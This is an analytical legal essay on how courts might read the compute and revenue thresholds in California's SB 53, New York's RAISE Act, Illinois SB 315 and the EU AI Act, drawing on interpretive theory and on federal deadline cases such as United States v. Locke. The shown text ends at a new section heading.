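# Literal and purposive reading of compute and revenue thresholds in AI safety law

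## The thresholds that decide which AI developers have safety duties

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set by law, above which an AI model or its developer is treated differently. A revenue threshold works the same way but uses the developer's annual revenue. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all used such thresholds in AI safety laws. Developers above the compute threshold must give certain information to the public or a regulator, and in the three states, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must provide considerably more.

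The numbers will usually make clear whom the law covers. Disputes arise when applying a number conflicts with the reason for it. A court or agency can then read the threshold literally, applying the ordinary meaning of the words and the number even if the result seems to miss the law's aim, or read it purposively, choosing or adjusting the meaning so that the result serves that aim.

Suppose a laboratory has raised several billion dollars from investors and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, twice California's threshold. The model is about as capable as any on the market, but the laboratory's revenue last year was only $20 million, and no larger company controls it. On a literal reading of California's law, the laboratory has to publish a short report when it releases the model and report serious accidents. It does not have to publish a plan for keeping the model from contributing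 to a catastrophe, the central duty in the law, because that duty starts at $500 million in annual revenue.

The text of California's act, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives some evidence of whether legislators meant the upper tier to exclude a frontier laboratory with little revenue but billions in the bank. Two passages support a purposive reading that would include it. Finding (k) refers to risks from "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" and to sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier", and the laboratory is small by revenue but not behind the frontier. A later section asks a state department to recommend updates that keep the upper tier aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers", which surely describes the laboratory. Finding (n) supports excluding it. There the legislators foresaw that models from smaller companies might one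 day pose catastrophic risk, and wrote that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". That looks like a decision to leave the gap for the legislature to close.

### Why legislators count operations and revenue

In these laws, an operation is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. A floating-point operation, which engineers often write as FLOP, uses numbers stored with a movable decimal point, while an integer operation uses whole numbers. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of adjustable values that turn an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of operations used in training, as counted under the law in question.

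By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 by 1.56 × 10^13 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models. That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and a bit over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 8,000 years to reach 10^26, while 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months.

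Legislators count the operations used to train a model because models trained with more of them have tended to be more capable, and the laws are meant to address what very capable models might do. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls training compute "a useful proxy" for capabilities and cites its link with scores on standard tests. The recitals of the EU AI Act (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, call for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

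Compute also has the practical advantage that a developer can usually tell in advance whether it will cross the threshold, because it has to reserve the chips before training begins, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Capability is much harder to know before the model exists.

Compute is a loose proxy for capability, though, and it gets looser with time. Epoch's own estimates account for newer training methods that get more capability out of the same number of operations. Increasingly capable models will therefore fall below a threshold that stays at 10^26 operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested after vetoing an earlier bill, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises policymakers to keep the ability to change both the values and the metrics.

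Revenue is a proxy for a developer's ability to bear the cost of compliance. It is an odd proxy here, because any developer above 10^26 operations has already spent a great deal. A statement supporting an earlier version of SB 53, quoted in a California Legislature bill analysis, described the covered companies as "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on training. A young laboratory may still have had very little revenue in the previous year.

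New York's legislature first set its threshold by spending. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a comparison written while the New York bill was awaiting signature, describes that bill as covering only developers who spent $100 million or more on compute. The hypothetical laboratory, which is rich but has no customers, would probably have met that test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a later amendment replaced the test with California's revenue threshold. Anyone asking a New York court to extend the revenue threshold to such a laboratory would have to overcome the fact that legislators gave up a test that would probably have covered it.

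### The wording of the four laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its thresholds in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. The section defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", so a model must meet both the foundation model definition and the compute threshold. On the ordinary meaning of the words, a system that only predicts protein structures could use ten times that many operations and still not be a frontier model.

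The compute count includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material, and reinforcement learning is training by rewarding good outputs.

A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who has used, or "intends to use", enough computing power to exceed the compute threshold. A developer can therefore become one on the first day of a training run. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had "annual gross revenues in excess of" $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it.

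New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats these definitions almost word for word in section 1420 of the General Business Law. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It also defines "person", which SB 53's own definitions do not, to include any "group of persons acting in concert".

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to adopt "the same core regulatory template", and the three states' numerical thresholds are identical. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, and omits the earlier wording about intended computing power. It still defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with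 more than 10^26 operations, which no model meets in its first week of training. Read literally, the Act might not cover a developer until its model's training had passed 10^26 operations. A court would probably reject that reading because it would give "initiates" almost no effect.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the article as it stood on July 27, 2026, classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under paragraph 2, a model is presumed to have such capabilities when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, regardless of its training compute. The article does not use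 revenue as a criterion.

| Law | Compute number and what it counts | Revenue number and what it counts | Who is covered | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, Business and Professions Code 22757.11 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training, later modifications included | More than $500 million in gross revenues, developer and affiliates together, preceding calendar year | Frontier developers; large frontier developers | January 1, 2026 |
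| New York RAISE Act, General Business Law 1420 | Same as California | Same as California | Same tiers, for models with a New York connection | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, section 5 | Same as California | Same as California | Same tiers | January 1, 2027; some duties January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 floating-point operations, cumulative, in training | None | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 |

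### What each tier has to do

In all three states, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report only has to give the release date, the supported languages and kinds of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The laws prohibit developers in both tiers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. California and Illinois also protect employees who raise safety concerns.

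A frontier developer above the revenue threshold is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties. It must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and how it secures the model's parameters against theft. It must also add summaries of its risk assessments to the transparency report and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. New York and Illinois also require it to provide a disclosure statement and pay a share of the administrative costs. Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, and both this duty and its framework duty begin in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives January 1, 2027 as the Illinois law's general start date.

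Besides determining which duties a developer has, the $500 million revenue line largely determines whether anyone can punish a breach. The main penalty sections of all three state laws apply only to large frontier developers. California's maximum is $1 million per violation; in New York and Illinois it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. The hypothetical laboratory would have a legal duty to report a critical safety incident, but the attorney general could not collect this penalty if it failed to do so.

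New York and Illinois have a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement. The provision applies to any person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term neither law defines. Both laws define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", and the drafters presumably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, but a court will have to infer that from the rest of the act.

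In the EU, the provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The hypothetical laboratory, at twenty times the EU threshold, would have all of these duties unless it could show that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk.

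### Definitions, exemptions and presumptions

A law can set a threshold in several legal forms, and the form affects who has to prove what. The three state laws put their compute and revenue thresholds in definitions. A model must be trained with more than 10^26 operations to count as a "frontier model", and a developer with $499 million in revenue is not a "large frontier developer". In an enforcement action, the attorney general would ordinarily have to prove that the defendant fits the definition. The developer would not have to request an exemption or justify one.

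Legislators could instead have required every frontier developer to publish a framework and exempted those with revenue of $500 million or less. The same companies would have the same duties, but a party claiming an exemption usually has to prove that it applies, and courts have sometimes read exemptions from protective laws narrowly. None of the four thresholds is written as an exemption. New York does exempt Empire AI, a public computing consortium, and academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, but these exemptions depend on the kind of institution and contain no number. Finding (k) makes California's revenue line sound rather like an exemption for small companies, but the drafters put it in a definition.

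Article 51 uses a rebuttable presumption, under which one fact establishes another unless the affected party proves otherwise. The EU regulates a model's capabilities and treats compute above 10^25 operations as evidence of them. A provider above the threshold can try to show that its model lacks those capabilities, and a provider below it may still be covered. The law's purpose can therefore be considered in the ordinary application of the article. In the three states, a purposive argument has to rely on an interpretation of the definition's wording or depart from that wording.

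### How many models and developers are above the lines

Nobody has an exact count, because developers often do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI's public list, which stops in mid-2025, contains 33 models trained with an estimated 10^25 operations or more. These models came from twelve developers, counting the names on the list. Epoch thought another 22 models were probably below that threshold but could not rule them out.

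Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26. Epoch estimates xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and rates that estimate as high-precision. It estimates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but labels that figure speculative and gives a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The range includes the legal threshold, so the public evidence does not show whether this model made Anthropic a frontier developer. Epoch gives no figure for eight of the 33 models, and some of those may also have been above 10^26.

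The compute estimates are much less precise than the statutory thresholds. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch infers compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimates 6.4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. If that were too low by the average error, the true figure would be about 1.4 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. The list also omits unannounced models, although the state laws can cover a developer as soon as training starts.

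Published accounts disagree on whether any model has reached the American threshold of 10^26. Brookings says in an explainer on SB 53 that no current model has, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above the current generation. Epoch estimates from training time and known hardware that Grok-3 has reached it. Epoch also lists models within a factor of ten of the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of several orders of magnitude. Epoch's account is better supported.

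Only projections are available for late 2026. In May 2025, Epoch expected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Neither projects the number of developers. If developers above 10^26 had as many models each as those on the mid-2025 list, 30 models would mean ten or eleven developers, but this estimate is little better than a guess. Better information on the upper tier should come soon, because New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements.

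### The absence of court rulings

No court appears to have interpreted any of these thresholds, and courts have had little occasion to. The New York and Illinois laws start in 2027, and California's has been in force only since January 2026. In all three states only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties, and the best-known developers are probably too far above the compute and revenue thresholds to gain much by contesting them.

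The first ruling on what the compute threshold means may well come from an employment dispute. SB 53 lets employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents sue over retaliation, and that protection applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. If an employer denied that it had used, or planned to use, more than 10^26 operations, the judge would face the question of how to read that threshold. For now, predictions have to rely on how courts have treated older numerical thresholds in fields such as pollution, employment and tax.

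## What literal and purposive reading mean when the text is a number

Lawyers have several overlapping names for ways of reading a statute, and a phrase in California's SB 53 helps to tell them apart. The act covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. Engineers often use "computing power" to mean speed, the number of operations a machine performs each second. The limit could therefore be read as applying to the total number of operations in training or to the speed of the machines.

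A literal reader who ignores the law's purpose might take "computing power" to mean speed and read the threshold as 10^26 operations per second. A developer would need 250 billion chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, to reach that speed, so the act would apply to nobody.

Textualists think judges should enforce the meaning a reasonable reader would have found in a law's words, in context, when the legislature passed it. That does not require literalism, and a textualist would not read the threshold literally here. The act's unit is "operations", with no mention of seconds. The act's next paragraph also adds the computing for later fine-tuning to that for the original run, which makes sense for amounts but not for speeds. A textualist can therefore read the threshold as a total without asking what any legislator wanted.

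A judge who reads by legislative intent asks what the people who passed the law meant, and may look for the answer in committee reports and speeches. Such evidence can mislead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, gives the threshold in an earlier, vetoed bill as 10^26 "floating-point operations per second". The staff had almost certainly confused a total number of operations with a speed. Textualists distrust such material partly because legislators vote on the bill and not on the analysis.

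A purposivist judge asks what aim a reasonable legislature would have had in passing these words, whatever individual members had in mind, and prefers the meaning that serves that aim. Such a judge would reject the speed reading, because it leaves the law covering nobody and so serving no aim. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, the Harvard professors whose teaching materials *The Legal Process* (1958) gave purposivism its best-known form, asked judges to presume that legislators were reasonable people pursuing reasonable purposes. But they also told judges not to give words a meaning they will not bear, so their purposivism gives little support for reading "$500 million" as some other sum.

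The line between textualism and purposivism is in dispute. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, a 2023 case about student loans, Justice Amy Coney Barrett defended common sense and context as part of textualism. Huang (2024) argues in *Rationalizing Absurdity* that the Supreme Court weighs consequences in such cases while denying that it does.

### Absurd results and drafting errors

Under the absurdity doctrine, a court may depart from clear words when they produce a result no legislature could have intended. Manning (2003), in *The Absurdity Doctrine*, traces the idea to the Supreme Court's earliest days and calls it a safety valve that the Court kept even in its most textualist periods. Legislatures write general language with limited time and foresight, so when clear words produce a result that offends widely shared values, the court assumes that the drafters would have fixed the problem had they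 noticed it. Manning doubts that courts can safely assume this. As Huang quotes him, he would let a court displace clear text only where the legislature has violated the Constitution.

Justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner would keep a narrow version of the absurdity rule. In *Reading Law*, quoted in Law & Liberty's *Mike Ramsey on Scalia and the Absurdity Rule*, they warn that correcting absurdities can be "a slippery slope". They would allow a correction only if no reasonable person could intend the result and the court can fix it by changing a word or phrase that is obviously a clerical mistake.

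A lost superscript would meet both conditions, because a court could see that the number was a mistake and what the right number was. Plain-text copies of legal documents often flatten 10^26 into 1026. If the enacted text contained that error, the threshold would be 1,026 operations, which a phone performs in less than a millionth of a second.

The laboratory imagined earlier, with billions from investors and $20 million in revenue, meets neither condition. A reasonable legislator could want the heaviest duties to depend on revenue, because revenue is fairly easy to check in a company's accounts. And no single wrong word explains why the laboratory falls outside the upper tier.

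Some critics think Scalia and Garner are too strict. A reviewer in the journal *Democracy* objected that their approach would let a vice president preside over his own impeachment trial, because the Constitution's literal words seem to allow it. Huang's version of the doctrine does not require a clerical mistake. It applies where the text is ambiguous, and a court may use it only to reject a reading whose foreseeable effects do not plausibly serve any legitimate aim. Even this version would not help an attorney general who wanted to bring the laboratory into the upper tier, since keeping compliance costs off young companies is a legitimate aim.

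### Clear numbers and unclear words

Most disputes will never reach the absurdity doctrine, because the number itself is rarely unclear. But lawyers can argue at length about which receipts are "gross revenues", which investors are "controlling" a developer, and which computing belongs to training.

Courts sometimes cite absurd consequences to choose between meanings that a law's words allow, and sometimes to nullify words that have only one meaning. Levin, Segal and Stanford (2019) treat these as separate practices. Choosing between meanings is ordinary interpretation, and most textualists accept that a law's stated aim can help with it. Nullifying text is a much larger step. A court that used SB 53's purpose to decide whether a doubtful kind of computing counts as training would be choosing a meaning. Using that purpose to cover a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would nullify the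 numerical threshold.

In practice the boundary is less firm. Dove, in *Absurdity in Disguise*, argues that courts uneasy about the absurdity doctrine have instead reached sensible results by finding "ambiguity" in the text. A number leaves little room for ambiguity, so a court would have to look for it in the words next to the number. An attorney general pursuing the hypothetical laboratory would have to argue that "gross revenues" might include money from investors. In ordinary use, revenue is what a business earns, while money from selling shares is capital. A judge who accepted the argument would be changing the $500 million threshold while claiming only to interpret it.

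### Rules that cover too much or too little

Any numerical threshold will sometimes produce the wrong result, and much has been written about what a judge should do when that happens. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, starts from the point that every rule generalizes. Legislators set a minimum driving age of sixteen because they want responsible drivers, knowing that the rule will be over-inclusive, since it bars some careful fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive, since it lets some reckless sixteen-year-olds drive.

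An official can treat such a rule as a rule of thumb and apply the reason behind it instead whenever the two conflict. Or the official can follow the rule even in the cases it gets wrong, which for Schauer is what makes it a rule. A police officer ordered to ticket everyone driving above 55 miles an hour has no say over what speed is unlawful, while one ordered to "ensure safe driving" has a good deal of say.

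Each AI threshold is both too broad and too narrow for its likely purpose. If the purpose of the compute threshold is to identify dangerous models, 10^26 operations covers a developer that trains wastefully and ends up with a mediocre model, but misses one that uses a better method to get a more capable model from half as many operations. Governor Gavin Newsom complained of such gaps when he vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, saying that "smaller, specialized models" might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so. If the purpose of the revenue threshold is to identify developers that can afford to comply, $500 million covers a company with large sales and larger losses, but misses the hypothetical laboratory.

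Courts find it easier to narrow a rule that covers too much than to extend one that covers too little. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, while turning away a bear extends it, and an official who extends a rule seems to claim more authority than one who declines to apply it. Whoever wrote the rule may also have left out other animals deliberately. Putting the laboratory in the upper tier would be like turning away the bear, because a court would impose duties and exposure to penalties on a company that the definition leaves out. Schauer cautions that this preference for narrowing assumes that wrongly using official power is worse than wrongly withholding it. Under a law about catastrophic risk, someone could reasonably think the opposite.

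Schauer suggests that American judges in practice give clear rules presumptive force, following them unless there is a very strong reason not to. They look briefly at the consequences and let moderately bad results stand, as when the Supreme Court enforced a filing deadline of "before December 31" against people who filed on that day. The laboratory's escape from the upper tier looks like a moderately bad result.

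None of this settles how to read the words around the number. Greenawalt, in *The Nature of Rules and the Meaning of Meaning*, asks whether a sensible view of how rules work commits anyone to a particular theory of meaning. There seems to be no reason it should. A judge can hold that a rule binds even where applying it does not serve its purpose, and still think that purpose helps establish what the rule is. That seems a reasonable approach to a statute with an exact number and fairly loose wording.

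### Rules, standards and the cost of applying them

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses the same choice by comparing costs. He calls a law a rule if lawmakers fix its content before people act, and a standard if a court or agency supplies the content afterwards. "More than 10^26 operations" is therefore a rule, while "a model that could cause a catastrophe" would be a standard. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards usually cost more to use, because people have to predict what a court will decide and the court then has to decide it. People are also more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

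On this account, the compute threshold is attractive because, before training, a developer can calculate how many operations it will use far more easily than it can assess how dangerous the model will be.

The case for a rule is weaker here, however. Writing a good rule takes work up front, which is worthwhile if the rule is used often enough, but this one may apply to only a dozen or so developers, all of which can afford lawyers. Lawmakers also have to keep revisiting the rule because the field changes quickly. California's Department of Technology, for example, must recommend every year whether to update the definitions.

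Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how simple the law is. Legislators could have written a detailed formula in advance that combined compute, spending and test scores. It might have fitted their reasons better but been harder to apply. So examples of bad fit do not by themselves show that judges should treat a threshold as a standard. Once a court has asked whether one developer near the line is really dangerous, every other developer near the line has to guess how the court would answer in its own case.

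### The argument for keeping to the number

The argument for literal reading assumes that the legislature knew its threshold would sometimes give the wrong result and enacted it anyway. For SB 53, the evidence for this is good. The Assembly Committee told members that more efficient training might reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm, and that compute alone might not remain the best proxy. It also told them that frontier developers making less than $500 million would face a less stringent transparency report. The drafters had therefore considered frontier developers with low revenue, so the law's treatment of the hypothetical laboratory is not an oversight. The assumption is less convincing for problems that nobody foresaw. Legislators can know that a proxy will sometimes fail without having considered every way it could fail, and in 2025 they could not have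 considered a training method invented in 2027.

Another premise is that the threshold is itself the product of a bargain. Late amendments to SB 53 raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee says the authors narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". A court that lowered the threshold again would give back to one side something it had conceded to get the law passed.

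That bargain is a strong reason to leave the $500 million figure alone, but it has much less bearing on the surrounding words. Nothing in the committee's account suggests that anyone bargained over the meaning of "material modifications". It is also somewhat awkward for a textualist to rely on the bargain, since the evidence for it comes from a committee analysis.

An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The legislature replaced that power with recommendations from the Department of Technology. This amendment deserves more weight than the others, because legislators who refused to let an official change the definition are unlikely to have expected judges to change it. A purposivist can reply that interpreting a definition is different from rewriting it. That is a fair reply for a word like "training", but not a very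 persuasive one for a figure like "$500 million".

The remaining premise is notice, meaning that developers need to know in advance whether the law covers them. SB 53's text supports this. According to the copy in AGORA, the department must consider whether a developer can determine its status before it starts training or deploying a model, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

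Lack of notice is a good objection to extending a duty, especially one that carries a penalty. It is a weaker objection to narrowing a duty, because a developer can hardly complain of unfair surprise when a court releases it from one, though other people might. Suppose an employee reports a danger, relying on SB 53's protection against retaliation, and a court later decides that her employer's model, though above 10^26 operations, was too weak to count as a frontier model. She would lose protection that she had under the statute's literal terms.

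### The argument from purpose

A purposivist assumes that a number in a statute is only a means, since how many multiplications a computer performs doesn't matter in itself. SB 53 supports this view because it directs the department to recommend definitions that will apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

The premise is true, but it does not follow that a court may substitute one means for another. Schauer's example is the Constitution's requirement that senators be at least thirty, presumably to ensure some maturity. If Congress decided that thirty-five was now a better measure and applied it instead, most people would say that Congress had done something wrong, however sound its reasoning. A body that may set a rule aside whenever the reason behind it supports a different result is not bound by the rule. Under SB 53, the department advises the legislature,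 which makes any revisions.

The stronger premise is that a court should not read a text in a way that defeats its stated aim. The findings at the start of SB 53 are part of the enacted statute, so even a textualist can use them to identify that aim. But "defeat" has to mean more than "serve imperfectly", or no under-inclusive rule would survive. Reading the compute threshold as a speed, in operations per second, would defeat the act because no developer would have any duties. Leaving one rich laboratory in the lower tier would not defeat it, because the laboratory would still have that tier's duties.

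If better methods later let most leading developers stay below 10^26 operations, the act could miss nearly all of the most capable models. The purposive argument would then be much stronger than it is when a single laboratory does so. Finding (n) would still be an obstacle, because it points to later legislation for such gaps.

### When the purposes conflict

The purposive argument is also harder to make because SB 53 has at least two purposes. A single sentence in finding (k) includes both exposing the risks of the most advanced systems and sparing smaller companies. Brookings describes the law's design in similar terms.

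A court can usually serve both safety and small business. These aims conflict when a small company has a dangerous model, and a judge who then appeals to "the evident purpose" favors one aim without giving a reason. The legislature decided how much of each aim it wanted when it set the numbers. A judge who looks past them to serve only one aim undoes that compromise.

It is also unclear how broad a purpose a judge should consult. The $500 million line may be meant to put heavier duties on better-resourced developers. Behind that is the broader aim in finding (d) of balancing AI's benefits against its risks, which would justify almost any result. Schauer notes that consulting the reason for a rule differs from deciding a case all things considered, but that the difference disappears if the judge keeps looking for the reason behind each reason.

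Purposive reading can narrow the law's reach as well as extend it. Suppose that in 2028 a company with $600 million in revenue trains a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, when the leading models use many times more. On a literal reading, the company is a large frontier developer with the full set of duties. Its lawyers could cite finding (k) and argue that the model is nowhere near "the very most advanced". They could add that the company is behind the frontier, and that the department's yearly review is meant to keep the definition of a frontier developer to those "who are themselves at the frontier".

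The company might well be right about the risk if dozens of stronger models were already on the market. It would also be asking for an exception, like the one for the guide dog, and courts grant exceptions more readily than they extend prohibitions. In the European Union, a provider could make much the same argument openly, because the number is only a presumption. In California, the company would have to persuade a judge to require that a model be at the frontier, though the definition mentions only computing operations.

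## Whether a court may change the number itself

U.S. federal courts have several times heard the argument that a number in a statute cannot be taken literally. None of those cases involves AI, and none would bind a California, New York or Illinois court interpreting its own state's law. They are still the best guide to what such a court might do if a developer asked it to ignore the 10^26 threshold, or an attorney general asked it to lower the threshold.

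### The miners who filed on December 31

A 1976 federal law required people with mining claims on public land to file papers with the Bureau of Land Management every year "prior to December 31" or lose their claims. The Lockes, who mined gravel in Nevada, had ten claims that brought in more than $1 million in the 1979–80 assessment year. Their daughter asked the Bureau's local office when the papers were due and, by her account, the staff told her December 31. On that day in 1980, the Lockes made a 700-mile round trip to deliver the papers by hand. The Bureau accepted the papers, but three months later it told the Lockes that they had filed a day late and their claims were void. Most miners could have staked the same claims again, but a 1955 law barred new claims on the Lockes' kind of deposit.

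In *United States v. Locke* (1985), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the family. Justice Thurgood Marshall accepted that courts should not read words literally when that produces a result the drafters plainly did not intend. But he thought a filing deadline almost always has to be read literally, because nearly any date would serve its purpose equally well. A judge therefore has no basis for deciding that Congress "really" wanted a different date. The legislative history gave no reason for choosing December 30 as the last day over December 31, or over any day in September.

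The Lockes also argued that filing a day late was substantial compliance. Marshall answered that if one day late was good enough, ten days late might be too, and that whatever new deadline a court set, someone would just miss it.

An older mining law required "not less than $100 worth of labor" on each claim every year, and in *Hickel v. Oil Shale Corp.* (1970) the Court had suggested that a miner who fell somewhat short might keep the claim. Marshall explained that this case was different because the $100 of work was only evidence of whether the miner meant to keep the claim, so a court could consider other evidence too. Under the 1976 law, missing the deadline ended the claim whatever the miner intended. Among the AI laws, Europe's rebuttable presumption works like the $100 requirement, and the American states' definitions work like the 1976 deadline.

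Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice William Brennan, thought that "prior to December 31" was a slip by someone who meant the end of the year. The same section contained another slip, "on" where only "or" made sense. A 1978 Bureau pamphlet had given the deadline as December 31. By the time of the case, the Bureau was also accepting mailed papers that arrived as late as January 19 if they were postmarked by December 30. Nobody had offered a reason for excluding the last day of the year, and the government conceded in its brief that careless drafting might explain it. Justice Lewis Powell dissented separately on constitutional grounds, because he thought the wording too uncertain to justify taking the Lockes' property.

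Stevens was probably right about what Congress meant, which is why the decision matters so much for other numbers. The majority enforced a figure that may well have been a mistake, against people who had tried to obey it. But Marshall limited his rule to civil cases and sent the case back so that the Lockes could argue that the Bureau's bad advice prevented the government from enforcing the deadline against them.

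### A deadline written backwards

The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 lets defendants move many large class actions from state court to federal court. If a federal trial judge sends such a case back, or refuses to, the losing side may ask a court of appeals to review the order. As enacted, the law required that party to apply "not less than 7 days after entry of the order". Read literally, this meant a party had to wait a week and could then apply at any time. Nearly every judge who considered the clause thought the drafters had meant "not more than 7 days".

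The intended meaning came so naturally that the Tenth Circuit, the first court to deal with the clause, treated seven days as the limit without comment until a law professor pointed out the actual wording. In the amended opinion in *Pritchett v. Office Depot, Inc.* (2005), Judge Ebel called the wording a typographical error. He cited a Senate committee report that described the provision as requiring an appeal within seven days, and he could think of no plausible reason for a waiting period followed by unlimited time to appeal. The correction made the employer's petition timely, since it was filed five days after the order, but the employer still lost because the lawsuit had begun before the Act took effect.

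The Ninth Circuit's *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Laidlaw Transit Services, Inc.* (2006) was a harder case. A transit union and fifteen workers had filed a notice of appeal in the wrong court after six days, and a proper petition after 43. The judges followed the Tenth Circuit and read "less" as "more", though they were "somewhat troubled" to be replacing a word with its opposite. That made the petition more than a month late. The judges thought it would be unfair to punish the workers for missing a deadline that nobody could have found in the statute, so they suspended some procedural rules and treated the two documents together as one timely petition.

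In May 2006 the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *Amalgamated Transit Union* (2006), and Judge Jay Bybee, joined by five colleagues, dissented. He pointed out that the Senate report was dated ten days after the president signed the Act, so no legislator could have relied on it when voting. He also denied that this was a clerical error of the kind courts may fix, such as a statute that called for a certificate "upon request" of a request, where the drafter obviously meant "receipt". He argued that "not less than 7 days" was grammatical and that people could obey it. Congress had written other waiting periods with no closing date, and *Locke* had established that a deadline may be arbitrary without being absurd. Bybee's larger worry was that if judges read "less" as "more", lawyers would have to check whether a court had reversed the meaning of any statute before relying on it.

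The original panel replied that the plain meaning of a statute is strong evidence of what Congress intended but not the only evidence, and that judges need not ignore what a law is for. The panel seems to have been right that the clause was a mistake, because the next paragraph of the Act gives the court of appeals only 60 days to decide, and hurrying the judges makes little sense if the litigants can take as long as they like. But Bybee's criticism of the Senate report is hard to answer, and it applies to much of the legislative history that lawyers might cite about AI thresholds. A report written after the vote can hardly show what legislators thought they were voting for, even if it shows how the staff understood the law.

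By 2008, five federal appeals courts had said that "less" should be read as "more". Judge Frank Easterbrook disagreed in the Seventh Circuit's *Spivey v. Vertrue, Inc.* (2008). Vertrue, a marketing company, had mailed its petition on the seventh day, and the court received it on the tenth. Easterbrook accepted the petition, which met the deadline as Congress wrote it but was late under the other courts' reading.

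Easterbrook noticed that none of the earlier courts had rejected a petition as too late, which makes their decisions less radical than they look. They had used the correction to accept petitions filed within the first week. He agreed with that result because a court can hold a premature petition until the week is over. But he would not reject a petition that complied with the enacted words. In his view, legislative history might help with an unclear text but could not reverse the meaning of a clear one.

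He also answered the worry that appeals would have no deadline. According to FindLaw's *Spivey v. Vertrue, Inc* (2008), a summary of the ruling, the general appellate rules impose a 30-day limit where a statute sets none. So the literal reading let parties appeal from the seventh day to the thirtieth, which is odd but workable. The Ninth Circuit had quoted the relevant rule in its own opinion and still described the statute as having no upper limit.

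Congress amended the clause in 2009, and it now reads "not more than 10 days". The amendment confirmed that the five courts had been right to read the limit as a maximum. It also raised the number from 7 to 10, which no court could have done by interpretation. Congress raised it because a reform of how courts count days had made weekends count toward short deadlines.

### Permit thresholds for greenhouse gases

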